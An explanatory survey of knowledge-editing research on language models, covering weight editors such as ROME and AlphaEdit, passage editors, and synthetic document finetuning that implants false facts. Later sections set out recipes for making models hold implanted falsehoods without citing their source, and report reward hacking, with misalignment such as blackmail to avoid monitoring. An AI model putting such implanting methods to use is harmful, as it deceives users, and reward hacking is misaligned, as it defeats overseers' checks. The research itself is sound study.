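Suppose we want to protect the key (0.6, 0.8) in the toy case. The only direction left for the edit is (0.8, −0.6). Without the penalty for large changes, the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The key (1, 0) now retrieves (0, 1), as intended, and (0.6, 0.8) keeps its value. But (0, 1), which ROME left unchanged, now retrieves (0.75, 0.25). The projection protects the keys in the sample, but it can disturb other keys more than ROME does.

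Real models have thousands of dimensions and therefore more room, but their keys extend at least slightly in nearly every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as empty when its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys extend along it, is below 0.01, so the protection is approximate.

The table shows CounterFact results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits in sequence.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
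|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is far better than the two earlier methods here, although specificity still falls by more than 20 points. Its advantage depends on the model. On GPT-J, MEMIT also reached 98.6% efficacy.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original experiments, got nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits, and then made more edits. The table shows efficacy, on which guessing would score about 50%.

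| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain if the first 5,000 edits had used up the null space, and Suresh and Hariharan say it could be an error in the evaluation. But other tests also show damage. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU exam questions fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by the 10,000th edit, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1.

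AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy and 80.0% specificity on Qwen2.5-3B, but it failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where efficacy stayed below 50%. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer, which may distort the value the edit is meant to produce.

The edited models also wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely bug in the text-generation code. Working around the bug seemed to fix the unedited models, but not the edited ones. They couldn't determine whether the remaining problem came from the software or from the edits.

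### Editors that leave the weights alone

Another approach stores new facts outside the model. SERAC keeps edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a small second model answers using the stored edit; otherwise, the original model answers. GRACE stores replacement hidden states and inserts one when the current state is close enough to a stored key. SCR keeps the new facts as ordinary text, searches for the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. None of these methods changes the original weights, so the model doesn't degrade as edits accumulate, but the system has to search its memory for every question.

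### Free answers and ripple effects

Efficacy compares the probabilities of two given answers. Another common test, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks its prediction of the next one. Neither test shows what the model would write by itself. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let edited models answer freely and had another language model judge the answers.

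Researchers have also tested whether an edit carries over to related facts. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France and name the mayor of Paris as the mayor of its city. The RippleEdits benchmark tests consequences like these. MQuAKE focuses on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine an edited fact with at least one other. Ren and colleagues measure a similar ability with related questions that use other names for the subject, causal relationships or the reversed fact.

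The table shows the percentage of correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, on a question-answering dataset called ZsRE.

| Method | One edit: edited question | One edit: related questions | Many edits: edited question | Many edits: rephrased question | Many edits: related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
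| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 8.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 4.0 | 38.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 41.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 |

ROME's efficacy falls from near-perfect on CounterFact to 36% here, even after a single edit, partly because reasoning models are harder to edit. AlphaEdit did better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the full sequence of edits, the model answered 69.5% of the edited questions correctly, but only 8.6% of the related ones.

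SCR was the best method by a wide margin, but it answered fewer than half of the related questions even though it could put the new fact in the prompt. So the way weight edits store facts is not the only reason these questions are difficult for this model.

GRACE rarely answered rephrased questions correctly, which shows that a system storing facts outside the weights must also detect when a stored fact applies.

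Weight edits can damage reasoning too. Average accuracy on maths problems fell by 2.7 points after ten edits with ROME and was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit caused almost no loss after 100 edits. Reasoning can also undo an edit. Ren and colleagues found cases in which the edited model produced the right next token, then returned to the old fact as it reasoned. *CRANE* (2026) describes a related trade-off in reasoning models that also process images. Edits made by finetuning generalized but destroyed the format of the models' reasoning, while methods that made shallower changes preserved the format but didn't generalize.

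Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the shape of the hidden states, which vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest spread is about 100 million times the smallest. The relative change from an edit is the size of the shift divided by the states' typical size in that direction. A shift of 0.01 is minor where the typical size is 10 but ten times the normal signal where the typical size is 0.001.

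For ROME and MEMIT, larger relative changes were associated with fewer successful edits (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96), but AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation. These measurements come from successive points in the same editing sequences, so both quantities could change just because edits accumulate. The theory also doesn't show that the weak directions affect the model's answers.

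Ren and colleagues call it a falsifiable hypothesis and say that weight editing may still work under carefully constrained conditions. Weight editing also has a speed advantage, because an edited model answers as fast as the original, while SCR has to search for facts and process a longer prompt each time.

### From single facts to passages

The methods described so far write facts that consist of a subject, a relation and a short answer. Many real updates are paragraphs, and for these the one value that ROME or MEMIT changes has to produce a long text. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *AnyEdit* that the influence of this change fades as the text gets longer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit became much less successful beyond about 30 tokens.

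An earlier method, UnKE, gives the edit more capacity. It uses gradient descent to adjust all the weights in one layer, where ROME changes a single table. AnyEdit instead divides the text:

1. Split the new text into chunks.
2. For each chunk, take the token just before it. Search for a change to that token's hidden state that makes the chunk likely, given the question and the earlier chunks.
3. Update the weights so that all these tokens produce their new states.

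The model then only needs to produce one chunk from each edited state, and each chunk leads to the next. Jiang and colleagues tested this on UnKEBench, a set of questions with long answers. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the target wording the model reproduces in order.

| Method | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 25.9 | 24.0 |
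| MEMIT | 38.0 | 28.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 42.8 | 38.3 |
| UnKE | 91.0 | 67.0 |
| AnyEdit | 94.9 | 80.0 |
| AnyEdit, adjusting a whole layer | 98.8 | 82.6 |

Adding the chunks to MEMIT raised the time per edit from 16 to 21 seconds. AnyEdit is still weak on rephrased questions, scoring only 43.5 on them in a second dataset.

### Where to place an edit in a passage

AnyEdit can cut the text into chunks of fixed length, which may split a phrase such as "the product of 2 and 3". *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) instead computes each token's surprisal, the negative log of the probability the model gives it, and starts a new chunk at the tokens with the highest surprisal. It applies the edit at the token just before each of these, where a change most directly affects what comes next.

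They also prove that the edit for one chunk disturbs another in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The same effect changed the value of (0.6, 0.8) in the toy case. Chunks cut at surprising tokens had an average similarity in meaning of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for chunks of fixed length.

This raised the average BLEU score, another measure of matching wording, on EditEverything, a set of long texts that includes maths, code, news and poetry. The average rose from 72.6 to 75.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 42.3 to 50.1 for Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B gained most on code, where its score rose from 50.8 to 70.5.

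But FT-UKE, a well-tuned version of ordinary finetuning, scored 99.9 on the same texts with Llama-3.1, so AnyEdit++ is far from the best way to make a model reproduce a passage. High scores for wording don't show whether finetuning damages other knowledge. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) added tests for such damage and still found FT-UKE better than the specialized editors. FT-UKE's average lead grew from 6.8 to 10.8 points as more passages were edited together.

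### Recalling one fact from an edited passage

A model can recite a passage without being able to use the facts in it. In *FABLE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a model edited with UnKE to learn a text about a man named John Mayne. When asked about his background in journalism, the model reproduced the whole text, but it couldn't answer questions about particular details.

They built a benchmark, UnFine, to measure this. Its hit rate is the share of detailed questions for which the model's answer contains every key phrase. Their own method, FABLE, edits in two stages. It first writes individual facts into layers 4 to 6, using question-answer pairs generated from the passage. It then adjusts layer 7 so that the model can produce the full text, with a penalty for disturbing the facts from the first stage. These are results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

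| Method | Whole passage (ROUGE-L) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.7 | 5.0% |
| MEMIT | 49.6 | 12.5% |
| UnKE | 93.4 | 20.6% |
| AnyEdit | 90.3 | 23.7% |
| FABLE | 97.8 | 53.3% |
| FABLE, facts only | 9.1 | 55.0% |
| FABLE, passage only | 94.9 | 7.6% |
| UnKE with the same question-answer pairs | 92.1 | 54.1% |
| AnyEdit with the same question-answer pairs | 17.7 | 41.3% |

Models edited with UnKE or AnyEdit reproduce more than 90% of the passage by this measure but answer fewer than a quarter of the detailed questions. FABLE more than doubles the hit rate. Wang and colleagues credit its two-stage design, but UnKE does just as well on the detailed questions when it is given the same pairs. The design's clearer benefit is that the model can still recite the passage almost perfectly. Even with FABLE, close to half of the detailed questions go unanswered, and the hit rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct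 was only 31.4%.

The choice of layer again made a fairly small difference. Writing the facts into layer 3, 4, 5 or 6 alone gave hit rates between 48.3% and 53.7%.

Wang and colleagues tested FABLE with only one edited passage at a time, so their results don't show whether it would avoid the breakdown that other weight edits cause when they accumulate.

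## One false fact implanted by prompt, by weight edit and by training documents

A model that can recite an edited passage often can't answer questions about it, so repeating a new fact is weak evidence that the model has learned it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) uses broader tests to compare three ways of implanting the same 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B: a system prompt, AlphaEdit (which writes facts into the weights while trying to preserve those already stored), and synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

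They measure belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in pretraining. It has three parts:

- generality, whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly
- robustness, whether the model keeps to the fact when someone challenges it
- internal representation, whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements

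"Belief" is shorthand for these measurements, and using the word doesn't settle whether a model believes things as people do.

### Four classes of fact and three routes

Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts by how strongly they conflict with what the model had already learned. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Class | Number of facts | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
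|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of one event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

Each fact comes with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. In the cake example, professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F instead of the usual 350°F and use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues classify this fact as egregious.

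For the first route, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For the second, another Claude model broke the description into single claims and put each into the form that AlphaEdit needs, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. SDF took three steps:

1. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, propose ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them once.
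2. Add a short tag to the start of each document, and mix 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
3. Finetune the model with LoRA to predict all this text except the tag.

The generated documents average about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens per fact. Writing them cost about $80.

The web pages and the tag are there to limit how often the model brings up the implanted fact where it doesn't belong. Without them, a model trained on false trial results for the ALS drug Relyvrio might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy. Many of the training documents begin with the implanted fact, so the model does better in training if it learns to raise that fact everywhere. With the tag in place, the model can learn to raise the fact after the tag instead.

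### Baking at 450°F in code, kitchens and budgets

Three tests measure how widely the model applies the implanted fact. The first gives the model a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. The second asks about a consequence of the fact without mentioning it, such as which safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The third asks for a rough estimate that depends on the fact through several steps, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last, and so on how hot they run. Another language model judges whether each answer fits the false account or the true one, and the researchers exclude ambiguous answers.

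Both the prompted models and the SDF models used the false facts in all three tests, though less reliably in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. The models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use them. For example, one false fact was an invented theory that traders unconsciously favor prices at Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, the prompted model and the SDF model both recommended the courses and cited the theory's fictional discoverer. The edited model gave ordinary advice for and against, without mentioning the theory.

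High scores for events after the cutoff are less informative. The true events were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the original model already found the false versions plausible. The scores also exclude questions the models declined to answer. The original model declined about 50% of open questions about these events, and the finetuned model declined about 20%.

### Challenging the model

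To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked the models to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. After the warning, both the prompted model and the edited model correctly answered that the amendment had failed. The SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%, the margin in the generated documents. In the debates, SDF models often defended their false facts with details from those documents.

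A prompted model can go back to the true answer because the prompt hasn't changed its weights. The true answer is still stored there, and the warning favors it over the one in the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting leaves the underlying belief as it was. Part of the drop could also be obedience, since the model is told both to accept the fact and to doubt what it was taught. SDF changes the weights, so the true answer is no longer as available as the false one when the model reads the warning.

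Longer reasoning didn't undo SDF either. Slocum and colleagues tested six facts on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of making it reason longer, up to 1,200 tokens. None consistently lowered its rate of false answers, and the model switched between the true and false answers while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. In one response, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Longer reasoning may have failed because developers haven't trained models to question what they know, in which case a future model could do better.

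### What the activations show

To test the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements about companies, plants and other ordinary subjects, then applied it to the implanted facts. For both the SDF models and the prompted models, the probe classified most of the false facts as true and the real ones as false. The exceptions were the most egregious facts. By this test alone, prompting seems to implant beliefs about as deeply as SDF, although adding the warning about false training lowered the prompted models' scores more than the SDF models' scores.

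In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They used SDF to put 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. The probe identified most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

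A probe can separate two groups of statements for reasons unrelated to truth. The generated documents use words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than web pages do, and the probe seems to have separated statements by how normal they sound. This word choice also makes the implanted facts easy to find. When Slocum and colleagues asked the SDF models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact.

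### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is weakest on egregiously false facts, where it fails on some tasks but not others. A model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models the true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither SDF nor prompting did well on these facts.

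Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-probability of the false option. This log-probability predicted how well SDF would later work, explaining about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success less well.

More training helps with these facts. The model learned the more plausible ones from 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while its acceptance of egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000. Repeating a smaller set of documents works less well. One egregious fact was a made-up convention among programmers for marking code that reviewers should skip. The model accepted it in 80% of answers after training on 40,000 different documents, but in only 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 documents. The pretraining text connects a law such as gravity to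 orbits, tides and many worked examples, so new documents that change the law presumably leave most of those connections intact.

### Is the comparison fair to weight edits?

AlphaEdit changes one link between a subject and an object at a time, but the cake fact is a story with many parts. Slocum and colleagues had trouble expressing such a story as single links. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" has nothing to connect it to Kansas. If a longer version names the state, the year and the subject, AlphaEdit's key also carries all the earlier words, because it comes from the activations at the end of the subject phrase. Writing many different versions of each claim did not consistently improve the results.

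The version of AlphaEdit that Slocum and colleagues used may also differ from the published one. They describe a change to the first weight table in a single feed-forward layer, while ROME changes the second table and MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers. They didn't compare SDF with AnyEdit or FABLE, two methods designed for passages. SDF also had far more text to learn from, and its developers had refined it on the Llama 3 model used in the main tests, though Slocum and colleagues tried several variations of every method.

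So the comparison is a poor guide to how well AlphaEdit handles the single facts it was built for. But the same weakness appears with single facts as well as long stories. In Ren and colleagues' single-fact tests, a model edited with AlphaEdit answered most of the edited questions but few of the related ones. An edit links the subject's key to a new value, but the calculation doesn't update other facts that should change with it. If the phrase "cake baking" now leads to 450°F, a question about burns in commercial kitchens may never activate the edited key.

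### Why many kinds of document matter

SDF avoids this problem by stating the fact and its consequences in many settings. To test how much this variety matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. With one prompt, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. More varied documents hardly changed the scores on direct questions but greatly improved those on practical tasks, consequences and estimates. The paraphrases also differ from the other sets in format, so going from one prompt to several changes both variety and format.

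Making the documents consistent with the description and stating the fact more directly helped a lot. Making the documents more realistic helped little, and whether they named real institutions, fictional ones or none made no difference.

Each document was also given a warning at the top, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened the model's belief only in the egregious false facts, although the model could recognize the warning when asked about it. Either the model doesn't use that ability during training, or training changes its answers regardless.

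The model's tendency to bring up the fact too often is harder to remove completely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined five SDF facts, including the cake one, and found that the models' internal representations were biased toward the implanted subject. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the model accepted the fact. Slocum and colleagues reduced the bias and preserved the belief by training on 8,000 documents with extra web text, but this required more computation.

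### Belief or role-play?

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to be someone who believes the fact. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish this from real belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, which a model might refuse to act out, but adds that this is only a slight improvement because models don't always refuse.

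Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that the SDF model is not just role-playing. They told the original model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in situations where acting on the fact would cause real harm. It relied on the fact much less than the SDF model did, at least for subtle facts and events before the cutoff. They also trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt described the fact as false and asked the model to pretend otherwise. That model went back to the truth once they removed the prompt. Ordinary SDF therefore has a different effect from training a model to pretend, but these tests measure only behavior, and a model could pass them by playing a role consistently enough.

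### Training one model to accept any fact in a tag

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, try to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a single model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its system prompt:

1. Collect many false facts and generate documents that treat each one as true.
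2. Before each document, insert a system prompt with that document's fact inside the tag.
3. Train the model to predict the document but not the system prompt.
4. Put a new fact in the tag, one that never appeared in training, and use the model as an ordinary chatbot.

They also trained the model on documents about true facts, so that it wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The training data also included ordinary requests with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant. An early version trained without these requests often stated the false facts even when the tag was absent.

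An answer counts towards the belief rate only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as its source, including in its reasoning. The original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions about unseen facts, because it usually cited the prompt when it acted on a fact. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 with each tenfold increase, reaching 0.86 after 10,000.

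These figures may be slightly high. Elsewhere, Sutradhar and Roger put the rate for answers that don't cite the prompt at about 0.54 with 100 training facts and 0.76 with 4,000, so the larger figures could include some answers that do cite it. The unseen facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was only about 0.16 with 100 training facts and about 0.6 with 4,000.

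Each fact came with 100 documents, so adding facts also added training, which could explain part of the rise. A smaller test kept the number of facts at 40 and varied the number of documents per fact. The belief rate rose from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Such a small gain from 500 times as many documents suggests that variety in the facts matters more than the amount written about each.

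Sutradhar and Roger compared the method with ordinary SDF by training 25 separate models on one fact each. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the prompt-conditioned model used its tagged fact nearly as often as these models did, except for events after the cutoff. It kept to the fact less often than the SDF models when a user asked whether it was sure and then insisted that authoritative sources stated the opposite, but more often than the original model did with the same prompt.

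Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag raised the belief rate further. But this trains directly on what the belief rate measures, so, as Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. For independent evidence, they translated the model's activations into words and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". The original model's translations contained many such words when a tagged fact was false. In the prompt-conditioned model's translations, these words were about as rare for false tagged facts as for true facts, both before and after the reinforcement learning.

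The method needs fewer resources than ordinary SDF, and it also preserved most of the model's ability to tell real places and companies from invented ones, which ordinary SDF on a single false fact weakened. Larger models may be less receptive, however. After training on 1,000 or more tagged facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on such facts about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

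### Implanted documents and later training

If an implanted belief were as deep as an ordinary one, it should also shape what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests can become misaligned in other ways, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being monitored. A known remedy is to state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misalignment mostly doesn't develop.

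Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, totaling roughly 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model accepted this view, even in debates, by behavioral measures adapted from Slocum and colleagues. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that it learned to cheat.

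The documents did not protect against misalignment and seem to have increased it. On a misalignment score that averages ten measures, training runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. The permission in the prompt kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. The documents had already raised one of the ten measures before reinforcement learning began, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that measure. They suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misalignment.

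A second set of documents did affect later training. They described models that cheat as also preferring to judge actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't seem to make. After the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often in moral dilemmas. Learning to cheat made little difference to the moral reasoning of a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

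Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association more easily than it can override an old one, which is consistent with its difficulty implanting egregiously false facts. But the gravity model failed some behavioral tests, while this model passed them and still generalized in the wrong direction. The evidence comes from one model and one training environment, and the implanted claim was a judgment about behavior, so the results might differ for a plain fact such as a baking temperature.

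### Updating facts through the prompt

A fact has less need to survive every challenge when the goal is to keep a model up to date with real changes. If a country elects a new president, the model only needs to use the new name when a question calls for it. In-context editing does this by adding the new fact to the prompt without changing the weights. When there are many updates, the system stores them and retrieves the relevant ones for each question, as SCR does.

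Retrieved text can override SDF. Slocum and colleagues showed their finetuned models simulated web search results that gave the true account, and acceptance of the implanted facts fell substantially. But results that gave the false account swayed the original model about as easily, so the reliability of a system that uses retrieval depends on the accuracy of the text it retrieves.

In-context editing has more trouble with multi-hop questions, such as what job the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters* had. The model has to find the author, then the spouse, then the job. An edit to the spouse changes the answer, but the model still has to look up the same three relations. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* that new facts often disrupt this sequence. When a new fact conflicts with knowledge stored in its weights,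 the model may try to resolve the conflict or stop early instead of going on to the next step.

They measured the disruption on 300 questions from the MQuAKE benchmark by comparing the relations that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looked up before and after an edit:

similarity = (sum of the similarities between relations in the same position) / (length of the longer sequence)

If the model used three relations before the edit and only the first two afterwards, the similarity is 2/3, or about 0.67. None of the four methods tested, three of which leave the weights unchanged, averaged above 0.65. The measure is strict, because one extra step at the start moves every later relation out of position. But accuracy also fell, and the methods that preserved the sequence better tended to be more accurate.

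Their own method, DecKER, has the model plan its reasoning before it sees any new facts:

1. Write out the steps with a blank for each unknown name, and note what type of thing belongs there, such as a person or a country.
2. For each step in turn, search the stored edits for one that applies.
3. Accept the best match if it scores high and well above the second best. Reject it if it fails both conditions, and ask the model to decide if it meets only one.
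4. Fill the blank from the edit if there is one, and otherwise from the model's own knowledge.

In the example, one stored edit makes Frederick IV the author's spouse. DecKER puts his name in the second blank and in every later mention, and the model then fills in his job. Because the plan doesn't name anyone, the model never has to reconcile Frederick IV with the real spouse.

A second version writes six plans, keeps the three with the least uncertain wording, and chooses the one whose filled-in names best match the expected types. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly. The last two columns cover the popular and random subsets of the RippleEdits benchmark.

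| Method | MQuAKE-CF (2,764 edits) | MQuAKE-T (96 edits) | RippleEdits, popular (266 edits) | RippleEdits, random (626 edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 7.0 | 42.0 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| MEMIT | 6.8 | 44.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Mello, which splits the question into parts | 11.0 | 57.7 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| EditCoT, which revises written reasoning | 36.0 | 74.6 | 31.6 | 22.3 |
| RAE, which searches a graph of facts | 54.3 | 50.9 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
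| DecKER, one plan | 57.8 | 80.9 | 46.6 | 46.1 |
| DecKER, six plans | 59.0 | 81.3 | 47.4 | 44.9 |

The two weight editors do badly here even though they were built to edit single facts like these. The number of edits can't easily explain AlphaEdit's 8.6% in the third column, since Fang and colleagues found that nearly all of 2,000 edits to a similar model succeeded when tested directly. More likely, the model doesn't use the edited facts as steps in its reasoning, which is also how AlphaEdit failed with the cake story.

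DecKER leads by a wide margin on RippleEdits but only narrowly beats RAE on MQuAKE-CF. RAE normally also looks up unedited facts in an outside database, but Wang and colleagues limited it to the same stored edits as the other methods. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EditCoT beat DecKER on MQuAKE-T, by 74.5% to 70.8%. The MQuAKE scoring is also lenient, because each question has three wordings and counts as correct if the model answers any one of them correctly.

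The six-plan version of DecKER needs the model's output probabilities to choose among its plans, but the one-plan version also works with closed models. With the one-plan version, GPT-4o-mini answered 69.7% of 300 MQuAKE questions correctly, compared with 67.0% with RAE and 11.0% with Mello. But DecKER relies on each step having one missing name and each update linking one subject to one object. The Kansas vote might fit that form, but the full account of how professionals bake a cake would not.
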